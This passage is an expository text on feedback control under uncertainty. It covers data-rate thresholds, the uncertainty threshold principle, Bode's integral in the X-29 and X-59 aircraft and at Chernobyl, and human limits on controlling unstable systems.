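So far the controller has been able to predict exactly what the plant will do to a given state. Suppose it knows that x lies between 0.9 and 1. If the growth factor is exactly 3, x will next lie between 2.7 and 3, a range of 0.3. If the growth factor could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, x will next lie between 2.25 and 3.5, a range of 1.25. The controller loses much more information about x in the second case.

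Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculated the effect on the data rate. Suppose that a plant with one state variable has a growth factor between a₀ − ε and a₀ + ε, and that the whole of this range lies above 1. The controller needs ε to be below 1 and a data rate of

R > log₂[ log((1 − ε)²) / log((a₀ − ε)/(a₀ + ε)) ]

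As ε shrinks to zero, this becomes the familiar log₂ a₀. The table shows the thresholds for a₀ = 3.

| Uncertainty ε | Range of growth factors | Threshold (bits per step) | Threshold if the highest factor were known to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 to 3.25 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.04 | 1.81 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 to 3.75 | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
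| 0.99 | 2.01 to 3.99 | 3.75 | 2.00 |

Okano and Ishii point out that planning for the most unstable plant in the range is not enough when the threshold is above one bit. With ε = 0.5, four bins would be enough for a plant with a known growth factor of 3.5, but the uncertain plant needs five.

The five bins also need different widths. Uncertainty about the growth factor matters most when x is large, because the plant multiplies the two. Okano and Ishii therefore make the bins narrower towards the ends of the range, unlike quantizers whose bins widen with distance from zero. With ε = 0.5, five equal bins narrowly fail because the outermost ones stretch too much, so the encoder would need six equal bins.

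The requirement that ε be below 1 is a different kind of limit, because more bits can't relax it. Suppose x = 1 and the controller receives this value exactly. If the growth factor is between 2 and 4, the best correction is −3, which leaves x between −1 and 1. In the worst case, x is as far from zero as before. With a wider range of growth factors, the worst-case error grows at every step, even though the controller knows x exactly.

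These results apply to controllers that don't learn the growth factor from experience. That restriction suits a plant whose growth factor may change at every step. If the factor is constant, a controller can first narrow down the factor's value and then work with a smaller ε and a lower data rate.

### A growth factor that varies at random

Okano and Ishii guard against the worst case, so they need a maximum and minimum growth factor. In some plants, the growth factor occasionally falls far outside any range a designer could set. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a plant whose growth factor is drawn at random at every step, with no limit on its size. The controller has to act before the new value is known.

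If the controller sees x exactly, its best correction cancels the average growth factor times x, leaving x times the difference between the actual and average growth factors. Each step therefore multiplies the average of x² by the variance of the growth factor, before any outside disturbance adds to it. A controller can keep the average of x² bounded only if this variance is below 1. The size of the average growth factor doesn't matter, since the controller can cancel it.

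The two approaches give different limits. If the growth factor is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of its average, its variance is ε²/3, which is below 1 for any ε up to about 1.73. The worst-case limit is ε = 1. Between these values, an unlucky run can make x arbitrarily large, but such runs are rare enough that the average of x² stays bounded.

When the data rate is limited, an exceptionally large growth factor can push x far outside the range that the encoder was prepared to describe. Earlier methods sent longer messages when necessary, with no limit on their length. Kostina and colleagues proved that a fixed, finite number of bits at every step is enough if the variance is below 1 and extreme values are sufficiently rare (the growth factor and the disturbances need finite moments of some order above 4). Their encoder has a special symbol to report that x has left the expected range.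 Both sides then zoom out until they find x again, as they do when the growth factor is known. The proof doesn't give the smallest number of bits that works.

### When actions have unpredictable effects

The plant's response to a correction can be just as uncertain as its growth. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a simple example to show that no optimal long-range policy exists if a plant's parameters are too uncertain. The plant follows the rule

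x(next) = a·x + b·u

where a and b take new random values at every step. The controller sees x exactly and knows the means and variances of a and b, but it has to choose u before it learns their current values.

Suppose the controller applies u = −g·x for some number g. The next state is then (a − g·b)·x, and if a and b vary independently, the average of x² is multiplied at each step by

(mean(a) − g·mean(b))² + var(a) + g²·var(b)

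The first term is the part of the average error that the correction leaves in place. The last term is the uncertainty that the correction itself adds. A stronger correction reduces the first term, up to the point of full cancellation, but increases the last. The best compromise is g = mean(a)·mean(b)/(mean(b)² + var(b)), which gives the condition for stability:

var(a) + mean(a)²·var(b)/(mean(b)² + var(b)) < 1

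*The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) proved that a linear controller can keep the average of x² bounded if this quantity is below 1, but not if it is above 1. A nonlinear rule wouldn't help, because the best g is the same for every x.

For a plant with mean(a) = 2, var(a) = 0.25, mean(b) = 1 and var(b) = 0.2, the quantity is 0.25 + 4 × 0.2/1.2 = 0.92. Without outside disturbances, the average of x² falls to about 18 percent of its starting value in 20 steps. If var(b) is 0.3 instead, the quantity is 0.25 + 4 × 0.3/1.3 = 1.17, and the average of x² grows about 24-fold in the same time.

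| var(b) | Best g | Multiplier of average x², best g | Multiplier of average x², g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.17 | 1.45 |

The last column shows a controller that tries to cancel the whole expected error. At var(b) = 0.2, the plant is unstable under this controller, but a more cautious one stabilizes it. At var(b) = 0.3, caution is no longer enough, because a weaker correction leaves too much of the error in place and a stronger one adds too much uncertainty.

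If b is known exactly, the condition reduces to var(a) < 1, the same limit that Kostina and colleagues use. Tesfatsion found the original argument of Athans and colleagues "somewhat heuristic" and gave a short proof for this case in *Parameter-Sensitivity Study for a Linear-Quadratic Control Problem with Random State Coefficients* (1978). Tesfatsion also ran 50 ten-period simulations of a plant with b = 1 and an average a of 2. The cost in each period combined the squares of the state and the correction. When the standard deviation of a was 1.0, at the threshold, the average total cost was 43.9. At 1.5 it was about 8,200. Above the threshold, the costs were also very unevenly spread, so an average could hide rare but enormous swings.

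*Further results on the uncertainty threshold principle* (Ku and Athans, 1977) extends the principle from this one-variable plant to a case with several variables. *A generalization of the uncertainty threshold principle* (Yaz, 1990) extends it to plants that also jump at random between different sets of parameters.

Discounting, or giving less weight to future costs, can hide the instability. Ku and colleagues were thinking of economic planning, where planners discount future costs and the multipliers a and b change unpredictably. Suppose each period's costs count for 80 percent as much as those of the period before. In the example with var(b) = 0.3, the weighted cost is then multiplied by 0.8 × 1.17 ≈ 0.94 each period, so the total is finite and an optimal policy exists. But under that policy, the average of x² still grows by at least 17 percent per period. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend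 checking stability separately from optimality.

### Information about the effects of actions

Unlike the limits on data rate and noisy links, the uncertainty threshold applies even when the controller knows the state perfectly. The controller fails because it can't predict what its own corrections will do. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each combination of state and response has a known outcome. The size of an outside disturbance doesn't depend on x, and even a large one can't make the average of x² grow without limit if a and b are known. But randomness in a and b causes errors in predicting a·x + b·u that grow in proportion to x and u, so the errors are largest when correction is most needed.

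The two kinds of limit nevertheless have similar mathematics. If a is known exactly, the condition becomes

½·log₂(1 + mean(b)²/var(b)) > log₂|a|

The left side is the formula for the capacity of a link with limited signal-to-noise ratio, with mean(b)² as the signal and var(b) as the noise. *Control Capacity* calls it the plant's control capacity when the aim is to keep the average of x² bounded, meaning the highest rate, in bits per step, at which corrections can remove uncertainty. With a = 2, the controller needs more than one bit per step, so var(b) must be less than a third of mean(b)². If an actuator ignores some commands at random and carries out the rest exactly, it must ignore fewer than one in four. The same limit applies to lost measurements, even though here the controller always knows x.

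An engineer can often improve a noisy link by adding an encoder and a decoder, but *Control Capacity* points out that no code can make up for an unreliable actuator, because the correction has to act physically on the plant. As with lost measurements, the exact limit depends on how rare large errors must be. Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller can keep the average of x² bounded for a up to about 3.6, but a can be no more than 2 if the controller must guarantee that x won't grow. *Control Capacity* also defines a weakest version of the limit, and a system that fails to meet even that can't be stable in any sense.

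Information about b can still help. Suppose the controller learns, before each correction, whether b will be above or below 1. With this one bit per step, it can correct more strongly when b is low and less strongly when b is high. The largest a for which it can keep the average of x² bounded then rises from about 3.6 to 6.4. No number of extra bits about x would raise it above 3.6.

The threshold also depends on a and b varying independently of each other and of their own past values. If a is always exactly twice b, the correction u = −2x cancels the error completely, however widely both numbers vary. If a is known, b is unknown but constant, and there are no disturbances, a single trial correction reveals b. The uncertainty threshold applies to the part of a plant's behavior that remains unpredictable after the controller has learned all it can from experience.

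## Does control fail suddenly, and how much margin do real machines need?

The limits on data rate, noise and uncertainty determine whether a controller can stabilize a plant, but not how well the controller performs when it only just meets them. A plant near its limit can be stable and still swing too widely to be useful, so engineers build in a margin.

### How errors grow near the limit

Suppose that random disturbances with a bell-curve distribution and variance N reach a plant with growth factor a, and that the controller receives R bits per step. Let V be the average of x². By the same entropy-power argument that rules out control at exactly the threshold, V can settle no lower than where V = a²·2^(−2R)·V + N, which gives

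V ≥ N / (1 − a²·2^(−2R))

In *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), Kostina and Hassibi proved a general version of this bound that holds for every encoder and controller. It covers plants with several state variables, disturbances with other distributions, and cost functions that include the effort of making corrections.

The table applies the bound to a plant with a = 2 and N = 1, whose threshold is one bit per step. For the last column, we assume that the machine breaks if x is ever more than 10 from zero, and that x follows a bell curve.

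| Data rate (bits per step) | Lowest possible average of x² | Steps with x more than 10 from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 650 billion |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1.01 | 73 | 1 in 4 |

The average of x² rises smoothly as the rate falls, and it becomes infinite only at the threshold. The risk of breakage rises much more abruptly. When the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.1 bits per step, the average grows about fourfold, while dangerous errors become about 200 million times as common. Someone who counted only breakdowns would think control had failed suddenly, although the rate was still above the threshold.

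The bound depends only on how far the data rate exceeds the threshold. A plant with a = 4 at three bits per step has the same minimum average of x² as one with a = 2 at two bits. Close to the threshold, halving the excess doubles this minimum. Extra bits hardly help when the rate is already far above the threshold. Three bits per step bring the minimum for a = 2 down to 1.07, and no data rate can bring it below 1, because each new disturbance reaches the plant before the controller can respond. In an example that Kostina and Hassibi plotted, cutting the rate below about 1.4 bits per sample brought "a massive penalty in cost", while raising it above about 4.3 bits made virtually no difference.

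Performance decays in this way because of the disturbances. *A Characterization of the Minimal Average Data Rate* (Silva, Derpich and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier result that, for plants without disturbances, a controller with any data rate above the threshold can do essentially as well as one with exact measurements.

*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* shows that bounding the average cost also keeps the average of x² bounded, if the cost grows at least in proportion to x². But if the cost leaves out some part of the state, it can stay low while that part grows without bound.

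### Erratic motion and simple codes

Baillieul (2002), in *Feedback coding for information-based control*, examined how feedback loops behave near the data-rate limit. One example is his earlier two-command controller, which works only for growth factors up to 2. With a growth factor of a = 1.9 and pushes of size 1, a state that starts at 0.1 stays between −1 and 1 but never settles, moving through −0.81, −0.54, −0.02, 0.95, 0.81 and 0.54. A state that starts at 0.101 follows almost the same path at first, but after ten steps the two are 0.6 apart and on opposite sides of zero. Predicting the motion far ahead therefore requires knowing the starting state very precisely.

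This controller also tolerates less disturbance as a approaches its limit of 2. If an unseen disturbance can push the plant at every step, the controller is guaranteed to hold the state only if the disturbance is at most (2 − a)/a times the size of the controller's own push. This maximum is 33 percent at a = 1.5, 5 percent at a = 1.9 and 0.5 percent at a = 1.99.

Zooming controllers are also vulnerable because the encoder and controller must agree on the current range. Gurt and Nair showed in *Internal Stability of Dynamically Quantised Control for Stochastic Scalar Plants* (2008) that a controller can keep the average squared state bounded even if it and the encoder start with slightly different ranges. The difference fades with time, which suggests that such a loop could also survive occasional transmission errors. Their method can work at rates close to the threshold, but only by making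 corrections less often. With a = 2 and one correction every ten steps, a disturbance can grow about 500-fold before the controller responds. Gurt and Nair add that performance gets worse near the minimum rate with any encoder and controller.

The codes that come closest to the minimum data rate vary over time and in principle need unlimited memory. *A Framework for Control System Design Subject to Average Data-Rate Constraints* (Silva, Derpich and Østergaard, 2011) studies a much simpler kind. The encoder adds a random offset, which the decoder also knows, and rounds the result to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. It then sends that value as a binary label, with shorter labels for more common values. The random offset makes the rounding error behave like independent noise, which is easier to analyze.

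Such a code can stabilize a plant with at most 1.254 bits per sample more than the minimum. One bit of this allowance covers the inefficiency of labeling each sample separately with a whole number of bits. The other 0.254 bits arise because rounding errors spread evenly across a bin, whereas the ideal error would follow a bell curve. Silva and colleagues proved in a 2014 paper that the same allowance is enough for any achievable level of performance. They also simulated a plant with one unstable mode, which had a growth factor of 2. The code needed about 0.45 bits more than the theoretical minimum for the same performance. With less than three bits per sample, the controller did almost as well as one with exact measurements.

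The allowance applies to every sample, so it grows with the sampling rate. A controller that balances a one-metre stick and samples ten times a second may need up to 12.5 bits per second above the threshold of about 4.5. At a hundred samples a second, the allowance is 125 bits per second. An engineer who samples faster to reduce delay may therefore need a much faster link.

### Suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

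Even with unlimited information, a controller can't suppress disturbances at every frequency. Disturbances can be slow, such as a steady change in the wind, or fast, such as vibration. A feedback loop's sensitivity, |S(ω)|, is the factor by which it multiplies disturbances at frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.1 reduces a disturbance to a tenth of its size, and a sensitivity of 2 doubles it.

Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, limits what any controller can achieve:

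∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·Σr

The integral runs over all frequencies from zero up, and the sum adds the growth rates r of the unstable modes. The equation applies to linear loops whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. If there are no unstable modes, the right side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies exactly balances amplification at others. Any unstable mode makes the right side positive, so amplification must exceed suppression.

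Suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, which contributes −2.3 to the integral. If the plant is stable and the amplification spreads evenly over the next 10 radians per second, disturbances in that range grow by a factor of 1.26. If the plant instead has an unstable mode with a growth rate of 1 per second, the factor rises to 1.72.

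The data-rate theorem contains the same sum of growth rates, and Nuno Martins and Munther Dahleh connected the two results in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (2008). For a plant that moves in steps and a link with capacity C in bits per step, they proved that

average of min(0, log₂|S|) ≥ Σ log₂|λ| − C

where the average covers all frequencies and the sum covers the unstable eigenvalues. The left side counts only suppression. It is zero if the controller suppresses nothing, and it becomes more negative as the controller suppresses more. The controller has to use part of the capacity to stabilize the plant, and only the rest is available for suppressing disturbances.

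With a = 2 and a capacity of 1.1 bits per step, only 0.1 bits are left. If the controller uses all of this on the slowest tenth of the frequency range, it can at best halve the disturbances there. With a capacity of two bits, one bit is left, and the controller can reduce the same disturbances by at most a factor of 1,024. A controller close to the threshold can therefore stabilize the plant but do little to reduce disturbances.

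### Respect the unstable

In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) argued that control engineers had neglected Bode's integral, which adds up the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies. He called this quantity "dirt" and compared a designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from place to place but never get rid of it. Many designers by then used software that chose the controller for them. Stein compared this software to a remote-controlled digging machine whose operator never sees where the dirt ends up.

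In theory, a designer could spread the amplification so thinly over a very wide range of frequencies that it did no harm. This would require the hardware to respond exactly as planned over the whole range. Real hardware does so only up to its available bandwidth. Almost all the amplification has to fit below that frequency. If it spreads evenly there and the controller suppresses nothing, the sensitivity is

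e^(πr/Ω)

where Ω is the available bandwidth in radians per second.

Stein used this formula to explain why people can't balance short sticks. He put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the sensitivity is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 5.2 for a 25-centimetre stick and 13 for a 10-centimetre stick. The higher the sensitivity, the more precise the person has to be. At a sensitivity of 5, an error of about 20 percent in how the loop responds can make it unstable.

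### The X-29

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In a stable aircraft, the lift acts behind the centre of gravity, so the tail has to push down to keep the nose up, which adds weight and wastes lift. The X-29's designers avoided this by letting the lift act ahead of the centre of gravity, but this meant that any upward movement of the nose increased the lift and pushed the nose up further. They wanted only a slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the lift acts further forward at lower speeds, where the instability became severe. In some conditions the growth rate reached 6 per second, so an error doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

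He went through the hardware to find the available bandwidth. The sensors responded well up to 120 radians per second, the air around the control surfaces up to about 100, and the actuators that moved those surfaces up to about 70. Fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate set the lowest limits, about 40 radians per second.

The pilot also needed the aircraft to follow commands well up to about 3 radians per second. Stein assumed that sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to that point and then stays level up to the available bandwidth. Bode's integral gives the height of the level part:

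peak sensitivity = e^((πr + Ω₁)/Ω)

where Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the pilot needs good performance. With r = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40, the peak is about 1.7.

Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, measured as a fraction of a cycle. Stein found that a loop of this shape could reach at most 35 degrees. A peak sensitivity of about 1.3 would guarantee 45 degrees, but by his formula that would require an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had.

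Several design teams argued about the problem before agreeing that no controller could solve it. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It made 374 test flights without an accident, so the smaller margin was enough for a research aircraft. As a rule of thumb for later designs, Stein recommended an available bandwidth of at least ten times the growth rate, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

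### The X-59

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer, of NASA's Langley Research Center, checked Stein's calculation against detailed models of the X-29. He confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second but found a different cause. The main limit came from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and from how the controller compensated for them. The fuselage began to bend only at about 70 radians per second, and the computers sampled fast enough.

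Bode's integral still applies, but a better controller can increase the available bandwidth, which Stein treated as a fixed property of the hardware. In one of the models, Grauer found an available bandwidth of about 16 radians per second with the sensors and filters in place. It rose to about 40 when the controller also responded to how quickly the motion was changing, which let it correct the motion earlier.

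The X-29 also had less margin than Stein's formula predicts. At Mach 0.9, with a growth rate of 5.1 per second, the model of its main control system had a peak sensitivity of 2.7, while the formula gives about 1.6. Its phase margin was 35 degrees, equivalent to about 43 milliseconds of extra delay at the relevant frequency.

Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to fly faster than sound without a loud sonic boom. Its highest growth rate is about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's, but its long structure begins to bend at about 33 radians per second, which is also about half the X-29's. The X-59 is not much easier to control than the X-29 because its controller can act only over a narrower range of frequencies.

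The X-59 uses the same type of actuator as the X-29, so we might expect an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. With that bandwidth, Stein's formula gives a peak sensitivity between 1.5 and 2.2 for the most unstable condition, depending on how much performance the pilot needs. A curve that Grauer fitted to models of 203 flight conditions gives about 2.6. In some conditions, the phase margin fell to about 30 degrees.

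Like the X-29's engineers, the X-59's had begun with general military requirements and then set lower ones suited to the aircraft's mission, which the X-59 met. Grauer concluded that Stein's method explains why an unstable aircraft is hard to control but is too imprecise to set a design's margins. Engineers still need detailed models and simulations to set them.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

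Automatic controllers kept the X-29 steady by measuring its rotation and acceleration and moving its control surfaces, so the pilot didn't have to balance it. The pilot used the stick to command how fast the nose should pitch or how hard the aircraft should pull up, depending on the mode. Engineers call the fast automatic part the inner loop and the slower part that includes the pilot the outer loop.

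The plant with a = 2 shows how this helps. Suppose an automatic controller applies the correction −1.5x at every step and adds a command v from a person. The plant then follows the rule

x(next) = 2x − 1.5x + v = 0.5x + v

The person now steers a plant with a growth factor of 0.5. If the person holds v at 1, x settles at 2. If the person looks away and v returns to 0, x also returns to 0. The person needs information to decide where x should go, but none to keep it stable. The original plant still needs more than one bit per step, and the inner loop's sensors now supply that information.

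A computer can correct a growing error much sooner than a person can. The X-29's computers updated the pitch commands 40 times a second, and an error grew by only 16 percent between updates. The same error would grow sixfold during the 0.3 seconds that a person balancing a stick takes to react.

However, the person depends on the inner loop. If it stops, the growth factor immediately returns to 2. Stein said that when an aircraft's controller is "flight critical", its failure means that "you eject or you die". Even the best electronic equipment of the time failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours, which was far too often.

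Engineers therefore install several copies of the controller and use the output that most of them agree on. A set of three still works if one copy fails, and a set of five still works if two fail. If each of three copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

Copies of a controller can fail together, because they may all contain the same design error. The X-29 carried three digital controllers and three simpler analog ones as a backup. The Airbus A320, a stable airliner with electronic controls, used processors of two brands and software written by different teams. Voting also becomes harder when the copies differ. Each copy reads slightly different sensor signals, and a controller that keeps running totals can turn those small differences into large ones. The designers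 must decide how much disagreement counts as a failure.

An inner loop also works only within the limits of its actuators. Stein simulated an X-29 controller whose control surfaces had a limited speed. With small commands from the pilot, the aircraft overshot but settled. With larger commands, the surfaces reached their maximum speed, and when the commands were only slightly larger than that, the aircraft went out of control. This failure was sudden, unlike the gradual decay near a data-rate limit. A pilot may get little warning, because a good inner loop hides the aircraft's instability until the surfaces reach their maximum speed.

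A prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in this way while landing in February 1989. Investigators traced the accident to unstable oscillations involving the limits of the actuators. Engineers redesigned the controller, but another Gripen crashed from similar causes in August 1993. A further redesign succeeded. Designers of unstable aircraft have to limit what the pilot can command as well as what the controller does.

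### Stein's reading of Chernobyl

Stein's most serious example was the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. He relied on a 1986 seminar by Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, and said the interpretation in terms of control was his own.

Water boiled into steam as it flowed through the reactor. At low power, more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. At normal power, other effects outweighed this feedback and kept the reactor stable. The operating rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but the reactor had to pass through the unstable range whenever it started or stopped.

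The operators had reduced the power to about 700 megawatts for a test. While changing to different sensors, they failed to switch on the automatic control that held the power steady, and the power fell to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. They then withdrew more, until only six to eight remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

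When the test began, the amount of steam rose. In Stein's account, the automatic controller detected the rising power and inserted its rods at full speed, but it had too few rods and they moved too slowly to stop the rise. The power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's normal maximum. From the final rise, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same as for a ten-foot stick. A person can balance a stick that long, so the instability was not unusually fast.

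In 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so a rod inserted from its fully withdrawn position at first strengthened the reaction near the bottom of the core. So besides being slow, the corrections at first pushed the reaction there in the wrong direction.

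Stein also blamed the designers, who relied on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable range and let the operators switch off the circuits that enforced its safety. He argued that if those circuits had stayed on, they could have shut the reactor down in time, even after most of the operators' mistakes.

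## At what point do human controllers lose control?

From the 1950s onwards, engineers who studied pilots and drivers measured how fast an instability has to grow before people can no longer control it.

### The critical tracking task

*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) describes a direct way to find this limit. A person watches an error on a display and uses a control stick to hold it at zero. The plant has one state variable and a growth rate of r per second. The apparatus raises r until the person loses control, and the value of r at that moment is the score.

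The task leaves people little choice of method, because their response must be strong enough to stop the error from growing but not so strong that the error swings back and forth. The range between these limits narrows as r rises. Jex and colleagues compared people's measured responses with feedback theory and confirmed that the task constrained their behavior as intended. They found that the critical growth rate depends mainly on the operator's effective time delay, the total lag between a change in the plant and the operator's response to it.

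The operators in this research were well practiced and used an isometric stick, which registers how hard the hand pushes but barely moves. *Control of Unstable Systems* (Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, 1986) puts the limit of human control with stiff sticks at a growth rate of about 6.7 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected error doubles every tenth of a second.

### Why delay sets a limit

Suppose that a person pushes the error x back towards zero at a speed of k times the error that was present τ seconds ago, where τ is the effective time delay. The error then follows the rule

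rate of change of x = r·x − k·x(τ seconds ago)

Without a delay, any k greater than r makes the error shrink. With a delay, the person responds to an old error. If x is changing slowly, its old value is roughly its present value minus τ times its rate of change. Substituting this into the rule and rearranging gives

(1 − k·τ) × rate of change of x = −(k − r)·x

The error shrinks only if k is greater than r and k·τ is less than 1. Both can be true only if

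r·τ < 1

An exact calculation gives the same condition but allows somewhat larger values of k. The table shows the exact results for a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle give as typical for stick balancing.

| Growth rate r (per second) | Weakest correction k that works | Strongest correction k that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3.33 or more | none | none |

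At a growth rate of 3 per second, the person has to keep k within about 8 percent of the middle of the range. People's responses vary and they misjudge errors by eye, so they are likely to lose control slightly before the theoretical limit.

The condition applies only to a controller that corrects in proportion to the error. One that also responds to how fast the error is changing can, in theory, tolerate values of r·τ up to 2. One that keeps an exact record of its own earlier corrections can tolerate any known delay if there is no noise. Both methods perform worse with noise, however. By Leong and Doyle's bound, sensor noise is amplified by at least a factor of 2.7 when r·τ is 1, and 7.4 when it is 2.

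### Limits in aircraft, cars and laboratories

Allen and colleagues compared studies from 1954 to 1983, including tests of pilots in simulators and in flight, laboratory tracking tasks, and a critical tracking task installed in a car. They described each instability by its divergence time constant, 1/r, which is the time an uncorrected error takes to grow 2.7-fold.

| Operator | Shortest controllable time constant | Growth rate (per second) | Doubling time |
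|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 2 | 0.35 s |
| Well-practiced vehicle operator | 0.3 s | 3.3 | 0.21 s |
| Well-practiced, ultimate limit with a steering wheel | 0.2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Well-practiced, ultimate limit with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 6.7 | 0.10 s |

If people correct in proportion to the error, the shortest time constant they can control roughly equals their effective time delay. The X-29's highest growth rate, 6 per second, lies between the last two rows. So without the automatic inner loop, even a well-practiced pilot with a suitable stick would have been close to the limit of human ability.

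Allen and colleagues warn that these limits are too optimistic for people who are taken by surprise. When a vehicle's behavior suddenly changes, the operator at first keeps controlling it in the old way, and then has to detect the change, work out what has happened and adopt a new response. In laboratory experiments with simple changes, detection alone typically took between 0.5 and 3 seconds. An inexperienced operator who is prepared can just about handle a time constant of 0.5 seconds, but at that rate an error grows about 400-fold in 3 seconds and may by then be too large to correct.

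A car can change in this way if its rear wheels lock during hard braking. A sliding wheel can't produce a sideways force, so nothing at the back of the car resists a small turn, and the turn grows. Allen and colleagues calculated a time constant of 0.27 seconds for a typical car at 40 miles per hour and 0.24 seconds at 60. In their model, a driver who keeps steering as usual can't stabilize the car, however strongly they respond to what they see. The driver has to respond differently to the car's rotation, stop correcting for slow drift, and look further ahead. Even then the margin is small, but the car slows quickly, and the driver only has to keep control until it stops.

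They tested this with ordinary drivers, who approached a coned lane at about 40 miles per hour and had to stop within 180 feet. A valve changed how likely the front and rear brakes were to lock, and the drivers didn't know what the test was for. When the rear brakes were most likely to lock, about a third of the drivers had serious trouble as judged by the direction the car faced when it stopped, and half did as judged by how fast it rotated. In 12 runs, the drivers hardly steered, and in half of these the car spun at close to the calculated rate. Many other drivers kept adequate control of an unstable car, roughly as expected for a time constant between the limits for ordinary and highly practiced operators.

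The critical growth rate depends mainly on delay, so anything that slows a person's responses should lower it. In the early 1980s, engineers installed the critical tracking task in cars to detect drunk drivers. Jex and colleagues also reviewed its use in comparing displays and in measuring workload, where the operator does the tracking task while doing another task.

### Ten bits per second

By the data-rate theorem, a controller needs at least 1.44 bits per second for each unit of growth rate. An inexperienced operator's limit of 2 per second therefore corresponds to 2.9 bits per second. A well-practiced operator with a stiff stick reaches 9.6 bits per second, close to a well-known estimate of how fast people can process information.

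Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. They calculate throughput from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The same method works for perception. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a champion at solving it blindfolded studies it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, which gives 11.8 bits per second.

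Their estimates for other activities vary:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Moving the forearm quickly between small targets | 10–12 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

Some of the higher figures may be too high because they leave out context. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from a comparison of 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word is from the conversation so far, and found about 13 bits per second for spoken English. This is an average for casual conversation, and people may be able to convey information faster.

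The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that the work seems to reveal a fundamental speed limit on conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski made the same objection in a published comment, arguing that unconscious control of movement involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

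Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning from images. They calculate, for example, that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about two bits of information about the angles of lines around them. Sauerbrei's objection concerns signals that the body uses at once and doesn't need to store, so their discussion doesn't answer it. His objection is weaker for reading and deliberate choice, which make up much of the work of supervising AI.

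Estimates of a person's information rate also depend on which differences in their actions are counted. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's information rate, because the text stays the same. In the critical tracking task, pressing the stick slightly harder changes the correction and therefore the outcome, so an estimate for tracking would have to include small differences in force.

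### Delay or data rate?

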